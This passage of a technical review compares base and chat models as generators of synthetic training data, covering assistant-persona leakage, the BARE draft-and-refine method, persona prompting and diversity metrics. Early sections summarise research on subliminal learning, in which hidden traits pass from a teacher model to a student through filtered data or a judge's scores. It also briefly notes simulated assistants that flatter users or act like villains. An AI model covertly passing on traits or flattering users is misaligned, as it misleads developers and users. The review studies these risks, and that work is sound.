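Other experiments examined which traits transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%. But even students of teachers that hated the colour or animal gave it a higher probability than the untrained model did, so some of what transfers may be an association with it rather than a preference for it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal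 Learning* (2026) reports that students also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

### Hidden traits and textbooks

Hidden transfer is therefore mainly a concern when a developer continues training a base model on textbooks written by that model's chat version. Other student models are more likely to pick up an assistant persona from visible wording. Even when the two models share a base, the student usually trains on plain text without a chat template, which is one of the conditions under which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found no effect.

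The number experiments are also very different from textbooks. They tested narrow preferences, such as a favourite animal or colour, whereas an assistant persona combines many habits. Textbook prose can convey those habits openly through its tone and choice of examples. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered prose, so using a generator from another family reduces the risk but does not remove it. Even a base-model generator may reproduce assistant text from its pretraining data.

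A chat model may still pass hidden traits to a student model even if it only judges drafts written by a base model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's scores alone passed traits to a student during reinforcement learning, for some pairs of traits but not others. Accepting or rejecting drafts gives the student much less information than repeatedly scoring the student's own answers. Still, if the judge rates drafts that sound like an assistant slightly higher, they will make up a larger share of the accepted set than of the original drafts.

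## How far base-model output is free of assistants and other speakers

A base model is not trained to act as an assistant, but its pretraining data usually contain a good deal of text by and about assistants. Web pages include chatbot output, developers mix instruction data and model-written documents into pretraining, and some teams deliberately add documents about AI. Recent base models can therefore write as an assistant when a prompt suggests one. The few available measurements suggest they seldom do so otherwise, though most come from small or older models.

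### Chatbot text on the web

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted stock assistant phrases in two pretraining corpora. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, which predates the spread of chat transcripts. It appears about 730 times in the 2.6 trillion tokens of the later corpus Dolma v1.7, or 0.28 times per billion. Phrases that report a machine's words, such as "the chatbot said", appear 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma, but their rate rose only from 0.36 to 0.54 per billion tokens.

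Openly labelled chatbot replies were thus still very rare in Dolma. Newer crawls probably contain more of them, and a phrase count misses any chatbot-written page that doesn't reveal its origin. Some developers try to keep such pages out of their training data. In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, says that the developers of the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 used no synthetic data and filtered other models' output from their web text.

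### Instruction data and rewritten text in pretraining

Developers now add far more assistant-style text than Dolma's web pages contained. Ettinger and colleagues list what went into Olmo 3's midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on selected data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives data shares for every training stage of a 688-billion-parameter Korean model.

| Model and phase | Tokens | Instruction data | Reasoning and agent data |
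|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 100 billion | 6.1% | at least 7.9% |
| A.X K2, stage 1 | 6.4 trillion | 3.5% | not listed separately |
| A.X K2, stage 2 | 1.4 trillion | 22.5% | 3.1% |
| A.X K2, first long-text stage | 220 billion | 10.8% | 41.5% |
| A.X K2, last stages | 140 billion | 9.1% | 47.8% |

The instruction data in A.X K2's second stage alone total about 315 billion tokens, nearly as many as the whole Pile. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists about 586 billion tokens, counting repeats, from a single collection of instruction-format data. Most of these tokens are mathematics and code.

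These figures overstate the amount of persona, because "instruction data" is a broad label. Five of Olmo 3's 6.1 percentage points are Flan, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions, usually with short answers. The other 1.1 points are examples the Allen Institute used to fine-tune its earlier Tülu 3 chat models. Šekrst found "as an AI language model" about 2,660 times per billion tokens in the Tülu 3 data. At that rate, Olmo 3's midtraining data would contain about 2,900 occurrences of the phrase, four times as many as all of Dolma, unless the team removed them.

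The fine-tuning examples in pretraining may also lack the markers that normally cue an assistant. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes pretraining data that included mathematics and code problems with answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The report contrasts these with the later fine-tuning data, which uses the chat template. If the problems and answers appear as plain text, a few-shot prompt with labelled problems and solutions may resemble them more than it resembles a printed textbook. The base model could then continue in DeepSeek-R1's style without any sign of a conversation. A developer can test this conjecture by comparing solutions generated from a few-shot prompt with solutions generated from a textbook opening.

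Rewritten web pages are a larger source of chat-model prose. For the same corpus, NVIDIA had a Qwen3 model rephrase pages of fairly good quality, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. These pages don't necessarily have an AI narrator, but they can carry a chat model's vocabulary and tone, and possibly weak hidden traits like those seen in subliminal learning. NVIDIA also had a different Qwen3 model write student-teacher dialogues about code.

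Developers will probably keep adding fine-tuning-style data to base-model training, since it serves the purpose for which they now build these models. Singh argues that early exposure to conversations and tasks gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) again includes such data for code, science and general subjects. A developer who only wants a model to generate varied textbooks has different needs from the companies that train these models.

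### Documents and personas added on purpose

Some researchers add text about AI to training data because they think it will affect how the finished assistant behaves. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers generated 14.9 million documents in which an AI chooses either a desirable or an undesirable action. The documents include news articles, science fiction and textbook chapters. Training on them therefore exposes a base model to AI characters even in textbooks, the genre that a data developer is most likely to prompt for.

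The team also prepared a filtered corpus, using a blocklist that targeted general discussion of AI and hostile machines in fiction. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. These shares don't estimate how much text assistants wrote, because this type of filter selects text by subject. It can remove a newspaper article about chatbots and keep a chatbot's explanation of friction.

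In another 2026 experiment, researchers added the persona directly to the pretraining data. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and appended a moral reflection of at most 128 tokens to one document in ten. The reflections were written from the standpoint of a designed assistant with a fixed charter and made up roughly 1% of all tokens. After the same supervised fine-tuning, attempts to extract harmful answers from a model trained with the reflections succeeded 1.7% of the time on average, 63% less often than for a model trained without them. Some of the confidence intervals overlapped, and the attacks rarely worked on the model without reflections either.

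This method makes a base model less suitable as a persona-free generator, whatever its value for safety. The model has learned that some documents end with an assistant's opinion of them, so it could add one to a chapter on explosives. A program can remove these opinions if they have a fixed marker, but the developer has to know that they exist, which is a reason to prefer base models with published training data.

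### An informal test of DeepSeek V3.1

An informal experiment gives some idea of how much detail a large base model can produce about assistants. The experimenter prompted the DeepSeek V3.1 base model with "The following is a conversation between a Human and", followed by GPT-5, Claude-5 or Grok-5. All three names referred to future models when the base model's training data ended. The model wrote 50 continuations for each name, at temperature 1 and with a 2,000-token limit. One Claude model summarised the results and another flagged texts for closer reading. The experimenter then sorted the themes of the coherent conversations into nine categories.

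Many continuations were incoherent, and a few turned into stories or papers about AI. Others convincingly imitated an assistant. One explained a pendulum step by step, one denied having feelings and offered to help, and another introduced itself as Claude, made by Anthropic. Other simulated assistants flattered users with vague scientific theories, claimed to be conscious or behaved like film villains. In some conversations the supposed human was clearly another chatbot.

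The experiment shows that the base model can produce many versions of an assistant, some stranger than any real product. It doesn't show how common each version is, because the experimenter selected examples and gave no counts for the categories. The experiment used one base model and one form of prompt. The experimenter took the conversations between chatbots as evidence that the web contains many such conversations, but instruction data in pretraining or confusion about who is speaking could also have produced them. The prompt named an AI, so the results don't show what the model would write after the opening of a physics chapter.

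### How often an AI narrator appears without an invitation

The closest available measurement is in *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026), which tested eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. The prompts included ten factual requests, such as one to explain how a combustion engine works. Each model answered each request ten times, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 (no self-reference) to 2 (strong self-reference).

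On the factual requests, the base models averaged 0.006, or about five points in total over 800 texts, so at most five texts referred to the model at all. The instruction-tuned models with their chat templates averaged 0.003. When the prompts invited the models to describe themselves, the base models' average rose to 0.72, and 12% of their texts contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just a language model". The instruction-tuned models averaged 1.90 on these prompts, and 53% of their texts contained such a disclaimer.

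Avoiding an AI narrator is therefore a weak reason to prefer a base model for technical subjects, since chat models rarely produce one there either. Avoiding the greetings, encouragement and closing summaries described earlier is a better reason, though Maczan's scores don't measure them.

Šekrst obtained higher rates with prompts about consciousness and inner life, which are close to a worst case. Checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a small base model trained on the Pile, produced 42,500 continuations, of which 62 seemed to contain a first-person claim to be an AI. Šekrst read these and found that all were accidental. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the rate was 1.8% at the end of pretraining and 31.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

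The OLMo 2 base model could write an AI character but seldom wrote as an AI itself. Across its checkpoints, 74% of its claims to be an AI followed prompts that began a story about a chatbot, and it made such claims in response to only 0.8% of direct questions. The rate did not keep growing as the model trained on more text, although Dolma contains some chatbot language. Given "As an AI language model, I don't have", the final base model assigned a probability of 0.96 to "access" and 0.001 to "feelings", roughly what one would expect from ordinary English. Fine-tuning raised the probability of "feelings" to about 0.25.

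The fine-tuned OLMo 2 models also showed much less of this behavior without their chat templates. The finished chat model's rate fell from 33.8% to 5.2%, not far above the base model's. A developer who can't obtain a base checkpoint may get part of the benefit by giving a chat model a plain document opening.

This evidence doesn't establish the rate for textbooks from a current base model. Maczan used bare requests instead of chapter openings, stopped the texts at 500 tokens and tested models from 2023 and 2024. OLMo 2 is small, and its pool of late pretraining data held 17 billion tokens of Flan (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026), far less instruction data than A.X K2 received. Even a low rate matters in a large collection. If five in 800 texts had an AI narrator, a collection of 30 million samples, the size of Cosmopedia, would contain nearly 190,000 of them.

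For a useful count, researchers could prompt models with openings and few-shot examples from human textbooks in several subjects. They would count computing separately because its chapters may discuss AI legitimately. They would test a base model trained with a large share of instruction data, one trained without any, one from before chat assistants, and a chat model for comparison. If 30,000 chapters from one model contained no AI narrator, the true rate would be below about one in 10,000 with 95% confidence (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts). A model-based filter like the one described earlier could flag passages, and people would check every flagged passage and a random sample of the rest. Researchers would count assistant register separately and compare it with the rate in human textbooks.

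### Cleaner checkpoints and what they give up

The surest way to avoid an assistant persona is to use a model whose training data predate AI assistants. Pythia and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J were both trained on the Pile, which does not contain the stock assistant disclaimer. However, these models produce lower-quality text. The Pile holds 383 billion tokens by Šekrst's count, whereas *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports training on 25 trillion. Only about half of the items that the much larger GPT-3 wrote for *Self-Instruct* were fully sound. There is no comparable figure for Pythia or GPT-J, but it would probably be lower.

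Old checkpoints are a poor choice for most technical textbooks. The developer would avoid a fault that Maczan found in fewer than one text in a hundred, but would probably get errors in about half the items. Old checkpoints make more sense for someone who needs to be nearly certain that the generator has no assistant to imitate, or as a control in the count described above.

The output of a model trained only on historical text, such as books printed before 1930, would be even freer of assistant language, because the training data would contain no chatbot text. Such a model might write a respectable chapter on levers or plane geometry, but it could not cover transistors, DNA or Python, and some of its chemistry and medicine would be wrong. There is also much less digitised text from that period than on the modern web, which limits how capable the model can become.

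Arcee AI released TrueBase, a checkpoint from partway through the training of its 400-billion-parameter model, *Trinity Large*. The model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, lists 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and no instruction data, but the checkpoint also missed the remaining 7 trillion tokens and the late phase in which developers lower the learning rate. TrueBase may still have learned from chat-model prose, since Singh reports that Trinity's training data included a large amount of rephrased web text.

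How much quality a model loses without task-like data seems to depend on the subject. In one test for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA continued pretraining for 100 billion tokens with synthetic questions and answers in the mix. The score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. Average scores rose only from 73.2 to 75.1 for code and from 87.6 to 87.9 for mathematics. The questions imitated training examples from public benchmarks, so familiarity with the format may explain part of the gain. The starting checkpoint may also have already learned from similar data. Still, the small gain in mathematics gives some hope that a base model trained without such questions and answers can write adequate school mathematics.

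A base model's age is not a reliable guide to its style either. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as the last model in its comparison not trained on earlier models' output. Davinci-002 matched human variation well, but the newer Llama 3.1 base model did better overall.

### The people who remain

Removing every assistant still leaves the human authors. A base model draws on a mixture of them, and a textbook opening selects for authors of textbooks, who also have opinions, colleagues and grievances. A continuation about friction might read like this (an illustration):

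> I have taught this topic at the same college since 1991, and every year someone insists that a heavier car must stop sooner. My late colleague Tom Barrow used to settle the matter with a bathroom tray and two bricks. The examination board has now removed the experiment from the syllabus, which I think is a mistake.

The physics is harmless and there is no assistant, but the passage has a narrator with a career, a named colleague and a complaint about an examination board. A student model trained on many such passages will learn to produce similar characters. Šekrst observed the same tendency in Pythia, which often answered questions about consciousness as a human, for example as someone discussing meditation or replying to a reporter. Post-training doesn't fully remove this tendency. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 chat model to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described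 a human day, with activities such as walking by a river or jogging in the park.

Some of the people who appear in generated text may be real. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 post-trained models short, neutral openings without chat templates. When the output of Llama models became repetitive, it included working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. These weren't base models, but the links probably came from pretraining data, so base models presumably carry the same risk. One DeepSeek V3.1 continuation contained a student's full name, university email address and date of birth. The model may have invented the student, but a developer can't tell from the text alone.

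Developers remove only part of this material before training. A.X K2's developers replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders in their own corpora but used public datasets as released. NVIDIA's pretraining mixtures include Reddit data, which is full of first-person opinion.

The assistants and other speakers in base-model output are part of the variety that makes a base model attractive, but they are a serious problem for someone who wants technical data with little about people or AI. A chat model's impersonal, encyclopedic style may suit that user better.

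The prompt can reduce how often people appear in the output. An opening in the style of a reference manual or an engineering standard makes anecdotes less likely than a preface or a lecture does. A filter for first-person pronouns and personal names catches many of the remaining mentions, but it needs exceptions for Newton, for Ohm's law and for the "we" of a derivation. Opinions are harder to filter because they often contain neither a name nor a first-person pronoun.

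## Training experiments with synthetic exercises and question sets

The extra variety in a base model's output is useful only if it improves the student model trained on it. Researchers test this by changing the generator while keeping the student and the number of training items fixed, then comparing the students' scores. Zhu and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of this kind for their method BARE (Base-Refine), in which a base model writes drafts and an instruction-tuned model rewrites each one. In school mathematics, the combination clearly beat either kind of model alone, but it is much less certain how much of the gain comes from the base model.

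### Three examples, a draft and a rewrite

For school mathematics, the method gives Llama-3.1-70B-Base a few-shot prompt with three GSM8K problems, and the model writes another problem with its solution. The program repeats this call until it has 1,000 drafts. A refiner, either Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or GPT-4o, then receives each draft separately, with the same three examples and instructions to correct errors, remove ambiguity and match the style of the examples without changing the theme.

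In one draft, 45 pupils are going on a trip in buses that hold 23 each. In the base model's solution, the school rents one bus and puts the other 22 pupils in a school van that isn't in the problem. The refiner changed the answer to two buses, but it also added to the question that the school has no van or other vehicle.

Zhu and colleagues measured variety by the average cosine similarity between items, so a lower number means more variety.

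| Material | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.313 | 0.421 |
| Emails | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.162 | 0.256 |
| Coding questions | 0.468 | 0.389 |

Outside coding, the base model's questions were more varied even though it ran at a lower temperature (0.7 against 1.0). On coding questions the order reverses because of the copying described earlier.

In mathematics, rewriting hardly changed the similarity, which was 0.305 after Llama refined the drafts and 0.302 after GPT-4o did. When the chat model also wrote the drafts, similarity stayed at about 0.42 with either refiner. The variety therefore has to come from the drafts. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reported a similar result for real text. A dataset that a model had rewritten to remove toxic language stayed about as varied as the original, while conversations that a model wrote from scratch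 fell into dense clusters. Rewriting can still reduce variety somewhat. In BARE, similarity rose from 0.350 to 0.406 for emails with the Llama refiner, and from 0.162 to 0.285 for newsgroup posts with GPT-4o.

Zhu and colleagues tested individual problems by mixing each synthetic one with three real ones and asking GPT-4o to pick out the synthetic one. GPT-4o failed for 44% of the base model's drafts, 51% of the chat model's problems, 54% of the drafts refined by Llama and 64% of the drafts refined by GPT-4o itself. Random guessing would fail 75% of the time, so GPT-4o did better than chance even on the best set.

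### What the student learned

The student was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model. It trained for four epochs on each set of 1,000 problems and then answered 500 GSM8K test questions.

| Training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8% |
| Llama 70B Instruct alone | 17.8% |
| Llama 70B Base alone | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o alone | 22.4% |
| Llama 70B Instruct drafts, Llama refiner | 25.4% |
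| 1,000 real GSM8K problems | 26.6% |
| Llama 70B Base drafts, Llama refiner | 29.8% |
| Llama 70B Instruct drafts, GPT-4o refiner | 30.8% |
| Llama 8B Base drafts, GPT-4o refiner | 32.8% |
| Llama 70B Base drafts, GPT-4o refiner | 35.8% |

The paper contains some conflicting figures. Even in the revised version of May 2025, the text gives 32.8% for the two 70B Llama models, but the tables and charts give 29.8%. The 32.8% figure is the result for the 8B base model with GPT-4o. The text also rounds the result for base-model data up to 22.5%. More seriously, one table lists 22.4% instead of 17.8% for Llama 70B Instruct alone, without an explanation.

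That discrepancy affects the paper's best-known claim, a 101% improvement over data from chat models. The claim compares drafts refined by GPT-4o (35.8%) with the output of a weaker chat model (17.8%). The improvement over GPT-4o's own data is 60%, which is still large.

With only 500 test questions, chance alone can produce gaps of several points. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

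√(p(1 − p)/n),

or about 2 percentage points for a score of 30%. The standard error of a gap between two students is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin.

| Comparison | Gap in points | 95% margin | Gap exceeds margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama chat data against no training | −4.0 | 4.9 | No |
| Base data against Llama chat data | 4.6 | 5.0 | No |
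| Base drafts with Llama refiner against base data | 7.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Base drafts with GPT-4o refiner against GPT-4o data | 13.4 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Base drafts with GPT-4o refiner against real problems | 9.2 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Base against chat drafts, both with Llama refiner | 4.4 | 5.5 | No |
| Base against chat drafts, both with GPT-4o refiner | 5.0 | 5.8 | No |

These margins treat the students' scores as independent. Since all the students answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would probably give narrower margins, but the paper reports only totals. The margins also leave out differences between training runs, which can be roughly estimated from another experiment in the paper. Zhu and colleagues repeated BARE with seven pools containing from 3 to 3,000 starting examples. The students' scores ranged from 29.8% to 36.8%, with no clear trend and a standard deviation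 of about 2.3 points. If pool size makes no difference to BARE, a gap between two single runs has to exceed about 6.5 points to be distinguishable from run-to-run variation.

### How much of the gain comes from the base model

For anyone choosing a generator, the important comparison is between base and chat drafts, and both gaps between them fall within the margin. The student reached 22.4% when trained on data from GPT-4o alone. It reached 30.8% when GPT-4o rewrote problems by Llama 70B Instruct, and 35.8% when GPT-4o rewrote the base model's drafts. Roughly 8 of the 13 points gained over GPT-4o alone therefore came without any base model.

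Zhu and colleagues conclude that using a base model is "a key reason" for BARE's success. The base drafts did better with both refiners, which supports this conclusion, but a single run of each combination can't establish the size of the advantage. Repeating the four runs with new drafts and several random seeds would take little time, since they report that fine-tuning takes minutes.

There is better evidence that more varied problems help a student model when the generator is held constant. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, had GPT-4.1 write variations on GSM8K problems and a newer OpenAI model solve them. They made seven datasets of nearly equal size, starting from as few as 0.1% of the GSM8K training problems and as many as 10%. In the narrowest set, every problem is a variation on one of about seven originals.

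They scored each dataset against a broad reference set that they had generated in the same way. Let N be the average distance from a synthetic item to its nearest reference item. Let W be the average distance when the matching has to cover the whole reference set evenly, and κ the average distance between two reference items. Their scores are

fidelity = exp(−N/κ) and diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ).

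A dataset of near-copies of one reference problem has high fidelity because N is small, but low diversity because most of the reference set is far from it, which makes W large.

The base version of Llama-3.2-1B was trained separately on each dataset and then tested on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose with the dataset's diversity (a correlation of 0.97) but had no statistically significant relation to fidelity. A student trained on the broad reference set did better than one trained on the original human problems. However, there were only seven datasets, and the narrow ones were far narrower than any a developer would deliberately use. The experiment also did not test base models as generators, because chat models wrote all the synthetic problems. Still, the result makes it plausible that the base model's more varied drafts helped in BARE, provided the drafts vary in their mathematics.

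### Tasks where refining did not win

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on five other tasks. HotpotQA and PubMedQA test how well a model answers questions about supplied documents. In the coding task, the model has to give the output of a described program. The last two tasks are sorting newsgroup posts by topic and detecting spam. The table shows results for data from the 70B Llama models, with GPT-4o as the refiner in the last column. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for spam detection, which is scored by F1, a measure that accounts for both missed spam and false alarms.

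| Task and number of test items | Base | Chat | Base drafts, Llama refiner | Base drafts, GPT-4o refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (100) | 53 | 55 | 54 | 56 |
| PubMedQA (100) | 73 | 73 | 79 | 63 |
| Coding (442) | 24.4 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| Newsgroups (500) | 29 | 30 | 49 | 47 |
| Spam (500) | 0.819 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.846 |

With the Llama refiner, BARE lost narrowly to the chat model on HotpotQA and coding and more clearly on spam. Using GPT-4o as the refiner eliminated the losses on HotpotQA and coding, but on PubMedQA it made the student much worse than the weaker Llama refiner did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model that is good at writing data can be poor at improving it. They kept their prompts general, so a prompt written for a particular refiner might do better.

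The differences on HotpotQA and coding are too small to rank the methods. The same is true of the 18.4% improvement the paper's abstract also reports over an established way of generating questions about documents. That figure comes from the 8B models on HotpotQA, where BARE scored 58 out of 100 and the chat model 49. The nine-point difference is within the margin of error of about 14 points, and it disappeared with the larger models.

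The clearest success is on newsgroups, with a lead of 19 points over the chat model. With the 8B models, the base model's posts scored 41% without refining and 40% with it, compared with 26% for the chat model's posts. The generators chose the topic of each post themselves, so the chat model may have neglected some of the 20 newsgroups. For spam, the team fixed the balance of the two classes in advance, and the advantage over the chat model was less consistent. If neglected topics explain the newsgroup gap, a developer could get much of the benefit by assigning topics in the prompt.

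The experiments were also small. When the team generated 10,000 items with the 8B models and made two passes instead of four, BARE still led, with 23.3% on coding against 18.1% for chat data. But all three coding students scored lower than those trained on 1,000 items, where BARE had reached 28.1%. The different number of passes makes this comparison imperfect.

### Variety from a chat model, with and without characters

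A developer who has only a chat model can ask it for variety in other ways, and Zhu and colleagues tried several with GPT-4o. The table gives the similarity of the generated items and, for mathematics, the student model's score.

| Method | Similarity, mathematics | Similarity, emails | Student, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request each time | 0.427 | 0.574 | 22% |
| Earlier outputs in the prompt | 0.398 | 0.511 | 17% |
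| Several items in one reply | 0.347 | 0.363 | 25% |
| Examples drawn from a larger pool | 0.463 | 0.511 | Not reported |
| Assigned characters | 0.308 | 0.580 | 24% |
| Llama 8B Base drafts, GPT-4o refiner | 0.295 | 0.379 | 33% |

Assigning characters is usually called persona prompting, although these personas are people such as nurses or sailors, not the assistant. It was the only one of these methods to match the 70B base model's variety in mathematics (0.313), but the student model gained almost nothing. The characters mostly changed the story around a problem, and a new story increases the variety measured with an embedding model even if the calculation stays the same.

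The method has another drawback for technical data with little about people, because it varies the text by adding people, each with a job and interests.

More elaborate characters don't add much either. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared detailed character descriptions with their opening words alone, such as "a PR manager" without the manager's specialty. Two large chat models answered 100 creative-writing prompts as each of 100 characters. The team measured repetition by how much a compression program could shrink the answers, so a lower compression ratio means less repetition.

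| | No character | Short description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.27 |

Asking Llama to match the length of a human answer, without giving it a character, lowered its ratio to 2.57, a bigger improvement than any character produced. Kambhatla and colleagues also examined two published sets of instructions that chat models had written as such characters. Both were more repetitive on every measure than two comparable sets written by people. These scores mostly measure wording, but the limited evidence on meaning is consistent with them. DeepSeek's answers using the short and detailed versions of a character had an average similarity of 0.79, and the character made less difference as the prompt got longer.

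A different kind of prompt, described in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), has done better. It asks a chat model to write several responses in one reply and state a probability for each. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write sets of 1,000 competition mathematics questions, five per call, and had Qwen3-32B solve them. They then fine-tuned three small Qwen models and averaged their scores on three mathematics tests.

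| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.8% |
| Direct requests | 30.6% |
| Several questions in one reply | 34.3% |
| Several questions with stated probabilities | 36.1% |
| Best variant of the method | 37.5% |

In *Verbalized Sampling*, as in BARE, training on data from plain requests to a chat model left students slightly worse than no training. Changing the prompt gained up to 7 points without a base model or a rewriting stage. On poems by a 70B Tülu model after preference tuning, the new prompt kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, while direct requests kept about a quarter. The two papers used different students and tests, so their gains aren't comparable. An obvious next experiment would run drafts from a base model and drafts from a chat model with this prompt through the same refiner.

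More human examples can also close the gap. In the experiment with pools of different sizes, every prompt still contained three examples, drawn at random from the pool. Students trained on data from Llama 70B Instruct alone scored 17.8% with a pool of three and more than 30% with larger pools. They caught up with BARE at around 100 examples, and at 3,000 both methods scored 33.4%. A developer who can collect a hundred good exercises may therefore not need a base model for a dataset of this size. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a dataset of a million items would need a proportionally larger pool.

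### Yield in a telecom pipeline

BARE turns every draft into a training item. Many developers would discard failures instead, and the yield would then determine how many drafts they need for each usable item. Shi, Macdonald and colleagues (2025), engineers at the telecom company Ericsson, measured the yield of a similar pipeline in *Think Less, Label Better*. Their pipeline generated questions about power failures in mobile networks, with step-by-step troubleshooting plans as answers. For each of 41 topics, a search system supplied relevant passages from technical documents, and the prompt included three examples from a pool of 50 that experts had checked.

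Qwen3-14B-Base drafted question-answer pairs, and Qwen3-8B, a chat model, rewrote the answers using the passages. For comparison, each model also generated pairs alone. A pair counted as usable if the passages could answer the question and fully supported the answer, and if the pair used the right technical terms and stayed on topic.

| | Base model | Chat model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 386 | 394 | 813 |
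| Usable pairs | 13 | 303 | 273 |
| Yield | 3.4% | 76.9% | 33.6% |
| Drafts per usable pair | 29.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Similarity of questions | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The number of drafts per usable pair is one divided by the yield. In the combined pipeline each draft also needs a rewrite, so a usable pair takes about six generations. If compute rises in proportion to model size and all outputs are equally long, the combined pipeline needs about 6 times as much compute per usable pair as the chat model, and the base model about 40 times as much. The judge also has to assess every draft. The base model's figure is imprecise because it rests on 13 successes. Its true yield could plausibly lie between 2% and 6%, or 18 to 50 drafts per usable pair.

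The comparison is uneven in two ways. The base model did far worse even though it is larger, with 14 billion parameters to the chat model's 8 billion. More seriously, the chat model, Qwen3-8B, was also the judge, so it rated its own answers in the chat and combined pipelines but another model's answers in the base pipeline. If it scores its own style of writing higher, the measured gap in yield is too large. Such a bias is unlikely to explain a difference between 3% and 77%, especially as some of the checks only test whether a technical term appears in the source passages. The base model may be bad at detailed plans, which is the reason Shi and colleagues give for refining its answers.

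The ranking changed with the material. On questions about mobile-network standards, 21.5% of the base model's drafts yielded usable pairs, compared with 26.8% for the chat model and 49.2% for the combination. That is 4.7, 3.7 and 2.0 drafts per usable pair. Counting rewrites, the combination needed 4.1 generations per usable pair, only slightly more than the chat model, and its questions were as varied as the base model's, with a similarity of 0.36 against 0.60 for the chat model.

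Shi and colleagues recommend the chat model for the most usable data at the lowest cost, and the combined pipeline for large datasets that need wide coverage. The advice is reasonable, but they didn't test it by training a student model on any of the data. They also didn't report effective semantic diversity, so it is unclear whether the 273 usable pairs from the combined pipeline cover a wider range of content than the chat model's 303. The study is the closest to a later replication of BARE, and it confirms the pattern in variety.

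### What the rewrite does to the voice

In both pipelines a chat model writes the final text, so that text may have assistant habits that the base model lacks. Neither study measured this. The similarity scores can't show whether it happened, because they mostly reflect what a text is about. If a refiner gave all 1,000 problems the same cheerful tone, their average similarity could still stay near 0.3.

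BARE's refining prompt forbids commentary and notes and tells the model to begin with the question, which should exclude the most obvious assistant phrases, such as greetings and closing offers. It also asks the model to match the style of the three examples, which come from a human-made dataset. But the instruction to improve the text leaves the model plenty of room to explain things in its usual way. In the bus problem, the draft's solution took three short sentences, while the rewritten one explains at length why the remaining 22 pupils need a second bus. This single example is weak evidence, because the correction itself needed some extra words.

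The students' results also don't show whether a refiner passes on assistant traits. For the mathematics, coding and document tasks, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models that were already chat assistants. When the 8B models generated the data for the coding and document tasks, the refiner and the student were both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Hidden traits should pass most easily between identical models, but this student already had any assistant traits the refiner could pass on. Testing for transfer would require a base model as the student.

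The effect on wording would be easier to measure. One could count stock phrases, closing summaries and distinct openings in the same 1,000 drafts before and after refining, and in human exercises for comparison. Openings are a promising measure because Banayeeanzade and colleagues found far fewer different ones in film reviews written by chat models than in real reviews. Training one base-model student on the drafts and another on the rewrites would then show whether any of the difference carries over to the students' writing.

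Until then, a developer who cares about voice can limit the refiner to replacing wrong solutions or to accepting and rejecting drafts. Replacing the solution might not have been enough to fix the bus problem, because its question was arguably unclear. Rejecting drafts lowers the yield, and at the telecom base model's 3.4%, nearly all drafts would be discarded, but school exercises with numerical answers should have a much higher yield.

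## Tests of how closely generated text matches human writing

Counting greetings or repeated openings detects only the habits that someone thought to look for. A broader test compares a collection of generated text with a collection of human writing. By this measure, text from base models is usually much closer to human writing than text from the chat models made from them. However, the text closest to human writing isn't always the best training data.

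### How MAUVE compares two collections

The usual measure is MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed to catch two kinds of failure. A generator can write things that people rarely write, such as the same sentence over and over, or it can leave out things that people do write. If P is the distribution of human texts and Q that of generated texts, KL(Q ‖ P) grows with the unnatural text and KL(P ‖ Q) with the missing text. But these divergences become infinite when one collection contains a kind of text that the other lacks. MAUVE therefore compares both distributions with a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and plots the point

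(exp(−c KL(Q ‖ R)), exp(−c KL(P ‖ R)))

for every λ between 0 and 1. The score is the area under this curve. It is 1 when the distributions match and approaches 0 as they move apart. Some papers multiply it by 100.

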